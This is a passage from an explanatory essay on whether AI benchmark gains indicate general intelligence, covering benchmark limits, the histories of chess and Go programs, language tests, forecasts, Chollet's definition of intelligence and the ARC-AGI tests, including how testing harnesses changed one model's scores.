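| Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Robust competence that carries over to new situations | Assumed | No |
| Salvaggio | An inner state that makes discernment possible | Yes | No |

Two people could agree about every benchmark score and still fill in the last column differently. By the definition in the *Nature* comment, general intelligence is already here, so later benchmark gains could add to it but could not bring it closer.

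### What a finite set of tests can show

A more basic doubt is whether any collection of tests could measure general ability. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, compare benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. Grover walks through rooms such as the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside.

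"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" argues that no dataset can represent general ability, because every dataset is finite, specific and tied to a context, while general ability is none of these. The paper sets AGI aside and discusses broad skills such as vision and language, but if the argument works for those, it should also work for AGI. It examines ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. About 45% of the images in ImageNet came from the United States, and only about 1% each from China and India. GLUE's makers gathered some 30 proposals from colleagues and dropped many for practical reasons, such as licensing problems. Yet when a Microsoft model beat the human score on GLUE's successor in 2021, the company called the result "an important milestone toward general AI".

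The main problem with benchmarks is how their tasks are chosen, not that they are finite. Nobody has a complete list of the tasks that matter, and benchmark makers choose tasks that are easy to collect and score. If someone drew 1,000 tasks at random from a complete list and a system got 90% right, the standard error would be √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.9 percentage points, so the system's success rate on the whole list would very probably be between 88% and 92%. Making a benchmark larger does not fix the way its tasks are chosen, which is why Raji and colleagues say that the solution is "not to add more rooms".

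So the argument shows that a high score on one fixed collection of tasks doesn't establish general ability, but it does not rule out all evidence of generality. Raji and colleagues themselves recommend audits, adversarial testing and the study of errors. These methods are finite too and can't prove that a model is general, but they can expose a false claim that it is. If critics chose new kinds of task after a model was finished, and the model kept succeeding, its generality would become more believable with each round.

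*Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) makes the stronger claim that benchmarks cannot characterise broader capabilities "even when aggregated". It presents this as a belief, but researchers can check whether combined benchmark scores predict success on tasks outside those benchmarks.

### A different route or a different competence

The phrase "a different kind of intelligence" can mean two things. A system might achieve the same competence in a different way, or it might have a different competence that happens to give the same answers on the tests. For example, three taxi drivers might be equally fast on a city's usual trips, though the first navigates by landmarks, the second by a mental map, and the third by a memorised list of routes. When roadworks close a main street, the first two find a way around and the third gets stuck. The first two have the same competence, achieved in different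 ways, while the third has a different competence.

Evidence about internal processes cannot settle which of these describes a language model, because the first two drivers also think differently and can still go to the same places. A better test is to change conditions in ways that should not matter to someone with the full ability. If models keep up with people on tasks that critics choose afterwards, and learn unfamiliar tasks from a similar amount of experience, they probably have the same competence, however they acquired it. If they match people only on tasks close to their training data, and need another round of training for each new kind of task, the competence is different. Uneven scores are consistent with either possibility, because a system that develops differently may acquire the same abilities in another order.

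The study of news sources could be extended into a test of this kind. Suppose raters gain one point for a correct judgement, lose ten for a wrong one and get nothing for declining. Someone who is right with probability p can expect to gain p − 10(1 − p) points by answering, so answering is better than declining only when p is above 10/11, or about 91%. If models told of these stakes declined in the doubtful cases, as people did without being told, their earlier confidence was probably a habit left over from training. If they kept giving confident ratings and losing points, their agreement with people would have concealed the lack of an ability.

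## What followed when past milestones were reached

AI systems have already passed several tests that researchers once expected to require general intelligence, so we can look at what followed. A system that passed might also have been able to do other tasks, which would make the system itself more general. Or developers might have used the same method to build systems for other tasks, which would support the first-step argument's unstated premise that the methods can be extended.

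### Chess

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They wanted a program that chose good moves by simulating human thought. Ensmenger (2011) explains in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* that chess also appealed to researchers for practical reasons, since it has clear rules and a rating system that gave them a number to improve.

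The winning method was minimax search, which does not imitate human players. A program works through its possible moves, the replies to each and so on, scores the final positions, and assumes that each side will choose its best move. Suppose one move allows replies that leave the program at +1 or 0, and another allows replies that leave it at +3 or −5. A good opponent will pick the lower number, so the moves are worth 0 and −5, and the program plays the first. If it finds the −5 before the +3, it can skip the +3 reply, because the second move is already worse than the first. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, lets a program look further ahead.

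IBM's Deep Blue searched chess positions using 480 specially designed chips. In its longer searches during the 1997 match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, it examined an average of 126 million positions a second, according to Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*. After an earlier version lost to Kasparov in 1996, the team decided that its search was good enough and spent most of the time before the rematch on how the machine scored positions. The new chips recognized over 8,000 features, such as trapped pieces and the safety of the king, and the team added some of them because of specific problems in the 1996 games. Deep Blue won the rematch 3.5–2.5, but much of the work that helped it win was useless outside chess.

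Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess. The computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed out that month, in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), that it could not recognize a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. Its method also did not transfer well to other problems. Ensmenger argues that minimax crowded out approaches closer to human play because it won tournaments and got stronger with each generation of hardware. John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, compared the result to what genetics would have produced if it had concentrated on racing fruit flies: "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

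Chess programs kept improving after 1997, and a smartphone app can now be stronger than Deep Blue, as Kasparov has noted. Ratings rose for decades and went well past the best humans without bringing other abilities any closer, which makes computer chess a clear example of what the different-kind view describes. But computer chess is only one method, and other methods may not have the same limits.

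### Go

Minimax worked badly on Go. SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*, a Czech history of AlphaGo, the program that eventually won, says a typical chess game has 35 options per turn and lasts 80 turns, while a typical Go game has 250 options and lasts 150 turns. That makes about 10^123 possible games of chess and 10^360 of Go. Go positions were also harder to score. A chess program can get a rough score by counting the pieces, but all stones in Go are worth the same. In 2011, when the best Go programs played like advanced amateurs, Ensmenger reported that some researchers hoped the game would lead to more widely useful methods than chess had.

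Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, 4–1 in March 2016. Its developers first trained a neural network on 30 million positions from strong players' games to predict where a person would move. The program then played millions of games against itself, and a second network learned from those games to estimate who was winning. During a match, the first network picked promising moves, and the second helped judge where they led. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had.

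AlphaGo could only play Go, but its method carried over to other games. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and beat an earlier version 100–0 after three days of training. Its successor AlphaZero started with only the rules, mastered chess within hours and beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, according to Soha's *Từ "Nước đi 37" chấn động toàn cầu*. AlphaZero still needed separate training for each game.

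The method depends on conditions that many tasks outside games do not meet. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) describes Go as a game with deterministic rules and a single reward at the end, a win or a loss. A program can therefore practise easily and always find out whether it succeeded. Formal mathematics is similar, because software can check each step of a proof. DeepMind's AlphaProof used a related method and, together with a geometry program, reached a silver-medal score at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. There is no equally reliable way to check whether a business plan is sound.

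People who worked on AlphaGo see a closer connection with general intelligence. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, says the breakthrough still informs DeepMind's work toward AGI. VietNamNet's *10 năm AlphaGo* quotes Chris Maddison, a member of the original team, as saying that language models rest on the same core technology, by which he means neural networks. But neural networks are much older than AlphaGo, so their use in both does not show that success at Go led to language models. The stronger link is reinforcement learning, or training by reward, which developers now also use on language models for problems with checkable answers.

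### Tests of language and common sense

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test. Each item is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. Grammar doesn't determine which noun "it" refers to, so Levesque expected that a program would need common-sense knowledge, much as Bar-Hillel had said of the word "pen", which can mean a writing tool or an animal enclosure.

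At the 2016 Winograd Schema Challenge, the best program got 58% right. By 2019 the best systems were above 90%. Researchers had trained neural networks to fill in missing words in huge amounts of text, then trained them further on tens of thousands of similar puzzles. One of these models, RoBERTa, scored 90% on the original schemas but only 79% on WinoGrande, a newer set whose makers had filtered out items that word associations gave away. People scored 94% on WinoGrande. RoBERTa's lower score on WinoGrande suggests that the original test was partly measuring word associations. In a later paper on the challenge's defeat, some of its designers accepted that systems had passed without having the general common sense it was meant to detect.

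GLUE, introduced in 2018, was meant to reward general knowledge of language over tricks for one task by testing systems on nine language tasks. Systems passed the human score in about 14 months. On the harder SuperGLUE, which included Winograd schemas, this took about 20 months, and Microsoft called its system's result a milestone toward general AI. These systems were less general than their average scores suggested, because developers usually fine-tuned a separate copy of the network for each task. A copy fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence followed from another could not summarize an article.

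Training on large amounts of text before any particular task has remained in use much more than the earlier systems built that way. Developers still use this method to build today's language models.

### General models overtake the specialists

In 2020 GPT-3 could attempt many of these tasks without fine-tuning, through few-shot learning from examples in its prompt. With 32 examples per task, it scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, while the leading fine-tuned system scored 89.0. Despite the lower score, this approach soon became standard. The benchmark measured only accuracy, so its scores didn't reflect the more important change, which was how little preparation each task now required.

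Three years later, OpenAI compared GPT-4 with the best earlier systems on seven well-known benchmarks. GPT-4 scored higher on six of them, including WinoGrande, where it scored 87.5%. These are the company's own figures, and OpenAI had included some of the practice questions for one benchmark, GSM8K, in the training data, but one model had still outperformed several systems that other developers had each tuned for a single benchmark.

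The same thing happened in mathematics. In 2024 AlphaProof and its partner program earned 28 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but people first had to translate the problems into a formal language. A year later Gemini Deep Think earned 35 points working in ordinary language.

General models can also use specialist programs as tools. In a company demonstration in March 2026, the Korean firm Enhans had its AI agents build a Go program in about 20 minutes while Lee Sedol gave spoken instructions. The Korea Herald's *Lee Se-dol returns to build with AI, not battle it* reports that after a short game, Lee thought the program was stronger than the AlphaGo he had faced. The playing strength came from an open-source Go engine that the agents had found and installed, so their success shows skill at assembling software more than a new ability at Go.

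The leading systems became much broader from Deep Blue to GPT-4, which fits the continuum view. But the largest gains in breadth came when researchers changed methods. Better scores with the old methods had not produced those gains, and no amount of progress in minimax would have led to GPT-3. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is better evidence for the continuum view, because scores and the range of tasks grew together while the basic method stayed much the same.

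### When critics change the test

The historian Pamela McCorduck described a pattern, known as the AI effect, in which people stop treating a task as evidence of intelligence once a machine can do it. A popular summary, attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, is that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. In 1950, Claude Shannon, who wrote the first article on programming a computer to play chess, expected that a good chess machine would force people either to admit that machines could think or to narrow what they meant by thinking. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter narrowed his meaning, saying "My God, I used to think chess required thought" in 1996, after an earlier version of Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov but lost the match.

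McDermott's article helps separate a fair revision from an evasion. He agreed that Deep Blue was not intelligent, or at most a "little bit" intelligent, because it was so narrow. But he rejected the popular argument that it didn't count because it searched "blindly". If a grandmaster unconsciously compared each position with 10,000 remembered ones and the right match simply came to mind, we would call it insight because nobody could see the steps. If a computer made the same comparisons, we would see all of them and call it mechanical. Any computation looks blind when we examine it closely enough, so this complaint would apply to every possible machine, however capable. The complaint about narrowness would not apply to a machine that could also discuss its games and learn other work.

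Revising a test is reasonable when a system passes it but turns out to lack the abilities the test was supposed to indicate. In people, skill at chess tends to go with other mental abilities, but Deep Blue showed that a machine can have the skill alone. Critics are being evasive when they reject a success for a reason that no further success could answer, or raise a new objection each time a machine overcomes the last one.

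In 2022, Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think* argued that AI was stuck on two old problems, reliability and coping with unusual circumstances. One of its examples, GPT-3's trouble with basic arithmetic, is now badly out of date. A critic can fairly drop that example and keep the two problems, because researchers can still test for both, as *Humanity's First Exam* does for reliability. If models began to pass such tests easily, the critic would have to accept that as progress or explain why the tests were poor.

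Enthusiasts can also avoid testing their claims. A company can announce a benchmark record as a milestone toward general AI, then move to a harder benchmark when that one saturates, without ever checking whether the expected general abilities appeared.

### How long hard tests last

Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Language models drafted the report, and human researchers checked it.

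| Test | Introduced | Result that ended its usefulness | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 2011 | Above 90% in 2019 | About 8 years |
| GLUE | April 2018 | Passed the human score in June 2019 | 14 months |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | Passed the human score in January 2021 | 20 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | 97.6% in September 2026 | 14 months |

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress. It lasted about as long as GLUE, but the best score on Tier 4 started at about 5%, while the first systems tested on GLUE scored about 70, compared with a human score of 87.

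Part of that rise might come from corrections. Epoch AI revised the problems in June 2026 and said the update addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems across all tiers. If Tier 4 had the same error rate and every correction turned a wrong mark into a right one, the corrections would add 42 points. The score rose by more than 90, so most of the improvement must be real. On the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam, the set of very hard academic questions, the best score has risen from 13.4% to 61.4%, so the test can still distinguish stronger systems from weaker ones.

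A benchmark's short life span shows that models improved quickly at the tested task but, as with reading clocks, it doesn't show why. Sarma and colleagues attribute short life spans to contamination and pressure to optimize for the tests, as well as saturation.

### How forecasts moved as tests fell

Experts have often misjudged when AI would reach a particular milestone, sometimes predicting it too early and sometimes too late. Simon and Newell predicted in the late 1950s that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about 40. After Deep Blue's 1996 match, McDermott told his students that computers would need many years to challenge the best players, but Deep Blue won the next match. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had invented the search method that AlphaGo later used, guessed that beating professionals at Go without a handicap might take ten more years, but it took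 about a year and a half.

Forecasts of general intelligence are harder to check because there is no agreement yet that it has arrived. The research group AI Impacts surveys thousands of AI researchers on when machines will outperform people at every task. Sarma and colleagues report that the median answer moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, to 2047, and AI Impacts has since moved it to 2042. In the 2023 survey, the median answer to a separate question about the full automation of labor was 2116, which is 69 years later. That difference between the two questions is far larger than any change that followed new benchmark results.

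On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for "weakly general AI" moved later, from April 2027 in a copy of the page from August 2025 to August 2028 in one from July 2026. The question requires a single system to do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd schemas
- do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, with fewer than ten such exams in its training data
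- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

Because of these criteria, rapid gains on other benchmarks need not bring the date closer. A model could solve every FrontierMath problem without meeting any of the four. Someone also has to run and document the tests, but the Loebner contest has ended and outsiders can rarely check how many SAT papers a company's training data contains.

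The passage of time explains much of the rest. In August 2025 the median date was 20 months away. Nothing had met the criteria by July 2026, so if forecasters had still expected a 20-month wait, the date would have slipped to March 2028, which accounts for 11 of the 16 months. Only the other five suggest that forecasters became more pessimistic, possibly about the paperwork rather than about AI.

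The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked more directly about current methods in a survey published in March 2025. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The different-kind view is therefore common among researchers, or at least was then. The result is weak evidence that the view is true, because experts have often misjudged single tests. "Current approaches" in early 2025 also may not describe how developers train models now, and respondents who doubted those approaches could still expect AGI soon from a new method.

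The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when AGI would arrive, defining it as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In the June 2026 results, the median date was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The institute has also found that experts underestimate how fast benchmark scores rise. If higher scores bring that kind of AGI closer, this would suggest that 2050 is too late. But an expert who holds the different-kind view could admit to having been wrong about the scores and still keep the 2050 forecast.

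## Skill versus the ability to learn new skills: Chollet's definition and the ARC tests

Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could do nothing else. François Chollet, then at Google, saw this as a predictable result of judging machines by their skill. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argued that a skill is evidence of intelligence only if we know how the system acquired it. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning. But developers can "buy" skill for a machine, as Chollet puts it, either by building in knowledge of the task, as IBM's team did, or by supplying so much training data that almost every situation resembles one the system has already met.

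Chollet's example of skill gained from data is a lookup table. It stores game situations along with a good action for each, and in a new situation it uses the action stored for the most similar one. With enough entries, the table could master any video game. But its ability to handle new situations depends only on how it measures similarity, and adding entries doesn't change that. Its scores could rise for years without any gain in generality, as the different-kind view predicts. Chollet concluded that solving a task with unlimited data or built-in knowledge "does not bring us any closer" to general AI.

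This also gives critics an answer to the charge that they change the standard for intelligence whenever a machine succeeds. If intelligence is the process of acquiring skills, no single skill, such as chess or Go, demonstrates it in a machine. The intelligence behind Deep Blue belonged mostly to its engineers, who could have gone on to solve a different problem. Chollet says a machine would demonstrate intelligence by learning efficiently across a broad range of tasks that its developers did not know in advance.

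### The formula

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks. In simplified notation, his formula is:

I = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

The scope is the set of tasks in the average. For each task, ω is how much we value it and θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it. C is a curriculum, one possible sequence of training situations and feedback, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only the curricula after which the system can solve the task, so a system that learns it in half its training runs gets about half the credit.

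The other three terms depend on algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Take the shortest program that solves the task. Each term is a length of code divided by the length of that program:

- **Priors (P)** are the share of the solution that the system already contains before training. Knowledge that is irrelevant to the task does not count.
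- **Experience (E)** is the relevant information that training offers and the system does not yet have, added up over every step.
- **Generalisation difficulty (GD)** is the share of the solution that is still missing if we take the system as it was before training and add the shortest program that handles every training situation perfectly. It is zero when the simplest behaviour that works in training also works afterwards.

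A system therefore scores well if it solves tasks very different from those it was trained on, while starting with little relevant knowledge and needing little new information.

### Ten examples or ten thousand

Suppose the shortest program that solves a puzzle is 1,000 bits long. Two systems each start with 100 of those bits, so P is 0.1 for both. Both always learn the puzzle and end with the same score, so we can set ω, θ and the probability to 1. We also set GD to 0.5 for both, and assume that each training example offers up to 90 useful bits.

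The first system learns all the information each example provides, so it has the missing 900 bits after ten examples. Its experience is 900/1,000, or 0.9, and its intelligence on this task is 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5.

The second system absorbs only 0.09 bits from each example, so it needs 10,000 of them. Because it learns so slowly, nearly every example still has 90 bits for it to learn, and the total comes to almost 900,000. Its experience is almost 900, so its intelligence is about 0.5 / 900, or 0.0006, although an ordinary benchmark would rank the two systems as equal.

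Seeing more examples does not in itself lower the score. A system that saw 10,000 examples but had learned the rule after the first ten would still score 0.5, because the rest would contain nothing new to it. In practice, though, 10,000 examples usually cover more of the possible situations than ten do. That leaves less to generalise to, so GD would be lower for the second system and its score would fall further.

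Built-in knowledge does not raise the score either. Suppose developers give a system 950 of the 1,000 bits, and it learns the last 50 from one example. Its priors and experience still add up to 1, but GD can be at most 0.05 because the system started with the other 950. Its score is therefore at most 0.05, a tenth of the first system's.

Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real model, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that solves a task, and an outsider would also need to know what was in the training data. Whoever applies the definition must also choose the weights ω. Chollet calls the value of one scope over another "entirely subjective" and recommends human tasks as the reference.

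Efficiency may also not be the right thing to measure. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. An elderly judge who now learns slowly may still be very good at weighing a difficult case, and most people would call that intelligence. Chollet offers his definition as a useful guide for research, not as the one true definition.

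### From grid puzzles to games without instructions

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to roughly measure intelligence as he defined it, without calculating it from his formal definition. Its puzzles control for priors by relying only on what developmental psychologists call core knowledge: objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry. Each puzzle comes with only a few examples, to limit experience.

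A puzzle consists of pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 cells by 30. The same rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A simple rule might be to keep the largest shape and delete the others. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers should not help.

Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop later founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs competitions on the tests and has produced two more versions. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes all three.

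| Test | Released | What it added | How people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Finding a rule from a few examples | About 30 seconds per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Rules with several steps, and symbols whose meaning has to be worked out | About 300 seconds per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Exploring, discovering the goal and planning | Median attempt of 7.4 minutes per game |

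ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player has a few keys, and in some games can also click on a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and the player has to learn by trial and error that the patrols are dangerous. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The designers also tried to make the games differ from one another, comparing them with a rough version of Chollet's program lengths. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 harder ones private.

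Scores depend on how many actions a player takes, since fewer actions mean less experience with the game. For each level, the number of actions in the human baseline is divided by the number the AI took, and the result is squared. An AI that needs 100 actions where the baseline is ten gets 1%. Levels are weighted by their number, so later ones count for more. In a game with five levels, an AI that matches the baseline on the first three but never finishes the fourth scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. One that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as the baseline on each scores only 25%. A low score can therefore come from slow learning as well as from failure to finish levels.

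The human figures need a similar caution. When ARC Prize (2026) launched ARC-AGI-3, it reported that humans score 100% and frontier AI 0.26%. But ten people tried each game, and the designers accepted a game if at least two of them finished it, so the 100% doesn't measure how a typical person did. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but the figure is plausible given how the designers chose the games. ARC-AGI-2 used a similar rule. ARC Prize (2025) reported that at least two people had solved each task within two attempts.

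### Seven years of scores

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Best competition entry | About 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Best competition result | 55.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Best competition entry | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
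| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9% |

ARC Prize itself measured the scores for the companies' models. The 0.50% for Opus 4.6 comes from an April rescoring, which is why it is higher than the best score announced at launch. Five AI companies sponsored the development of ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize says an academic panel audits the testing.

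Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow while language models were growing fastest. The 2020 winner searched through combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. In 2024 the best entries used test-time training, which briefly retrains a network on the examples in each puzzle before it answers. Late that year OpenAI's o1 and o3 made progress with a more general method, working through long chains of reasoning before answering. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that in March 2026 language models without this kind of reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1. As with the move from chess programs to GPT-3, the improvement required a change of method rather than larger versions of the old models.

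*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, finds that the best systems of the 2025 competition proposed a solution, checked it against feedback and revised it, repeating these steps until the answer stopped changing. The winner did this cheaply, at $0.20 per task according to ARC Prize.

The newest results are much more expensive. GPT-6 Astra's run that scored 62.7% cost $26,098 for 55 private games, or about $475 per game, and its run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they completed. Astra needed fewer actions than people to learn the games, but even its cheaper run cost about 19 times as much per game as a person who completed one.

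TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The importance of that result depends on which of GPT-6 Astra's two scores it should be compared with, because it would be a large gain over 62.7% but almost none over 99.9%.

### Why one model has two scores

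Astra's two scores come from two harnesses. A harness is the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions during a test. ARC Prize published results for both in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* on 3 September 2026, the day the model launched.

The Standard harness is the same for every company's model. The model can write notes and carry them forward, but it must select what to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record of the game when it gets too long.

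OpenAI had argued for this kind of memory in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the test. Its researchers found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

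The difference was even larger for Astra:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher using the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than using the Standard harness at maximum effort. There was presumably little hidden reasoning to preserve with effort set to none, so much of the gain probably came from keeping a better record of earlier moves.

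Both harnesses can be defended. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to win under the Standard conditions, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its report on that year's competition, lists memory among the abilities the games were meant to require. On this view, the adapter supplies part of what the test was supposed to measure. But people who took the test did not forget their reasoning after each move, and ARC Prize has no results for people who had to play from their notes alone. The adapter therefore probably gives the fairer comparison with humans, and the Standard harness the fairer comparison between companies. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness. The proper comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large gain.

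A harness can also contain the solution. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes one that researchers at Duke University built while looking at three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with and without it. The researchers had supplied a strategy that suited some games and not others. The adapter, by contrast, preserves reasoning and condenses a long record, which is useful in any long task. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* says rival developers cannot use the adapter, but TNW reports that it uses documented features that any developer can call.

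Other companies have claimed similar jumps. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, says it got Opus 5 to 99.95%, but this is its own measurement. Such claims are hard to judge unless someone checks them on the private games. To show how little a public score can mean, ARC Prize released a harness that gets 100% on all the public games by replaying human players' moves.

### Did the models learn to learn?

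The most direct reading of these results is that AI systems got better at reasoning about unfamiliar problems, which psychologists call fluid intelligence. Astra's play supports this. With the adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The baseline is the median for people who completed the level. It excludes everyone who got stuck, so beating it is harder than beating a typical tester.

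Astra's notes also suggest that it had worked out how the games operated. In a game with rotating and extending parts, it invented a shorthand for their positions and lengths, then wrote plans as short lists of changes, such as extending one part to 3 and retracting another to 2. A player that wins by trying everything would not need such notes and would use far more actions. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) called Astra impressive for this reason. He has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, so he had expected them to help. He thinks the key question is how robust the ability is outside the test.

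The second reading is that developers produced much of the skill by training models on similar tasks. There is good evidence that this happened for ARC-AGI-1 and 2. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. Yet the model referred to green and magenta in its reasoning, and matched each number to the colour ARC uses for it. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that ARC data must be well represented in the model's training.

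This can happen without a leak of the private puzzles. Developers can have a model invent new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, most private puzzles will resemble something in the training data. The winner of the 2025 competition shows how well this can work. A team at NVIDIA combined invented puzzles with test-time training to reach 24% with a small model of four billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Five to ten months earlier, o3, a much more broadly capable model, had scored 3.0%.

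The second reading is harder to establish for ARC-AGI-3. Its private games are deliberately different from the public ones, so practice on the public set should help less. But developers had the three preview games from July 2025 and the 25 demonstration games from March 2026, which gave them enough time to generate thousands of similar games. ARC Prize calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to exclude it from the official scores "to the extent possible". Outsiders cannot rule out such overfitting in Astra because OpenAI controls its training data.

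Counting actions does not solve this problem, because it measures only experience within a game, which is E in Chollet's formula. The score leaves out P, which includes anything relevant that Astra learned before the test. If Astra had practised on a million similar games, it could need few actions in a new one and still be an inefficient learner. Chollet foresaw this in 2019, when he wrote that AI systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes "should not be benchmarked using such a test". All current language models have far more knowledge than that, but it is unknown how much of it is relevant to these games, since the designers left out language and familiar symbols.

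One way to tell the two readings apart is to check whether Astra's other abilities rose with its ARC score. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 at launch on Artificial Analysis's combined index of other tests, the same as the model it replaced. Astra made fewer factual errors and did better on long knowledge work, but did worse on banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. These results seem to count against the idea that Astra had become a much better learner in general. Within days, however, Artificial Analysis revised the index to include harder tasks, and Astra tied for first place. Both versions of the index also measure a good deal of existing skill and knowledge, so a better learner might not stand out on either.

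Both readings could be partly true. Astra may have learned how to explore a game by practicing on similar ones, and still have had to work out the rules of each new game. It would then be useful to know how different from games a task can be before that habit of exploring stops helping.

### What passing does not prove

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at Astra's launch that people may look back and decide that AGI was created "about this time", possibly with this model. ARC Prize called the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

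ARC Prize warned at the test's launch that a top score would not be proof of general intelligence. Like Go, the test's games have fixed rules and definite ways to win, which most problems outside games lack. The TecStudio report on GPT-6.2 Astra describes a perfect ARC score but also complaints from users, and Zvi Mowshowitz found the model poor at working out what its user wanted.

Semafor reported in spring 2026 that Chollet had said any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would represent real progress toward AGI. The best score on the official leaderboard then rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in less than six months. Unless there is evidence of special preparation, anyone who accepted his statement in advance should count this as progress, even if a high score isn't enough to establish AGI. Someone who took the low scores in March as proof of a gap can't consistently dismiss the high scores in September.

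### What would count against the theory

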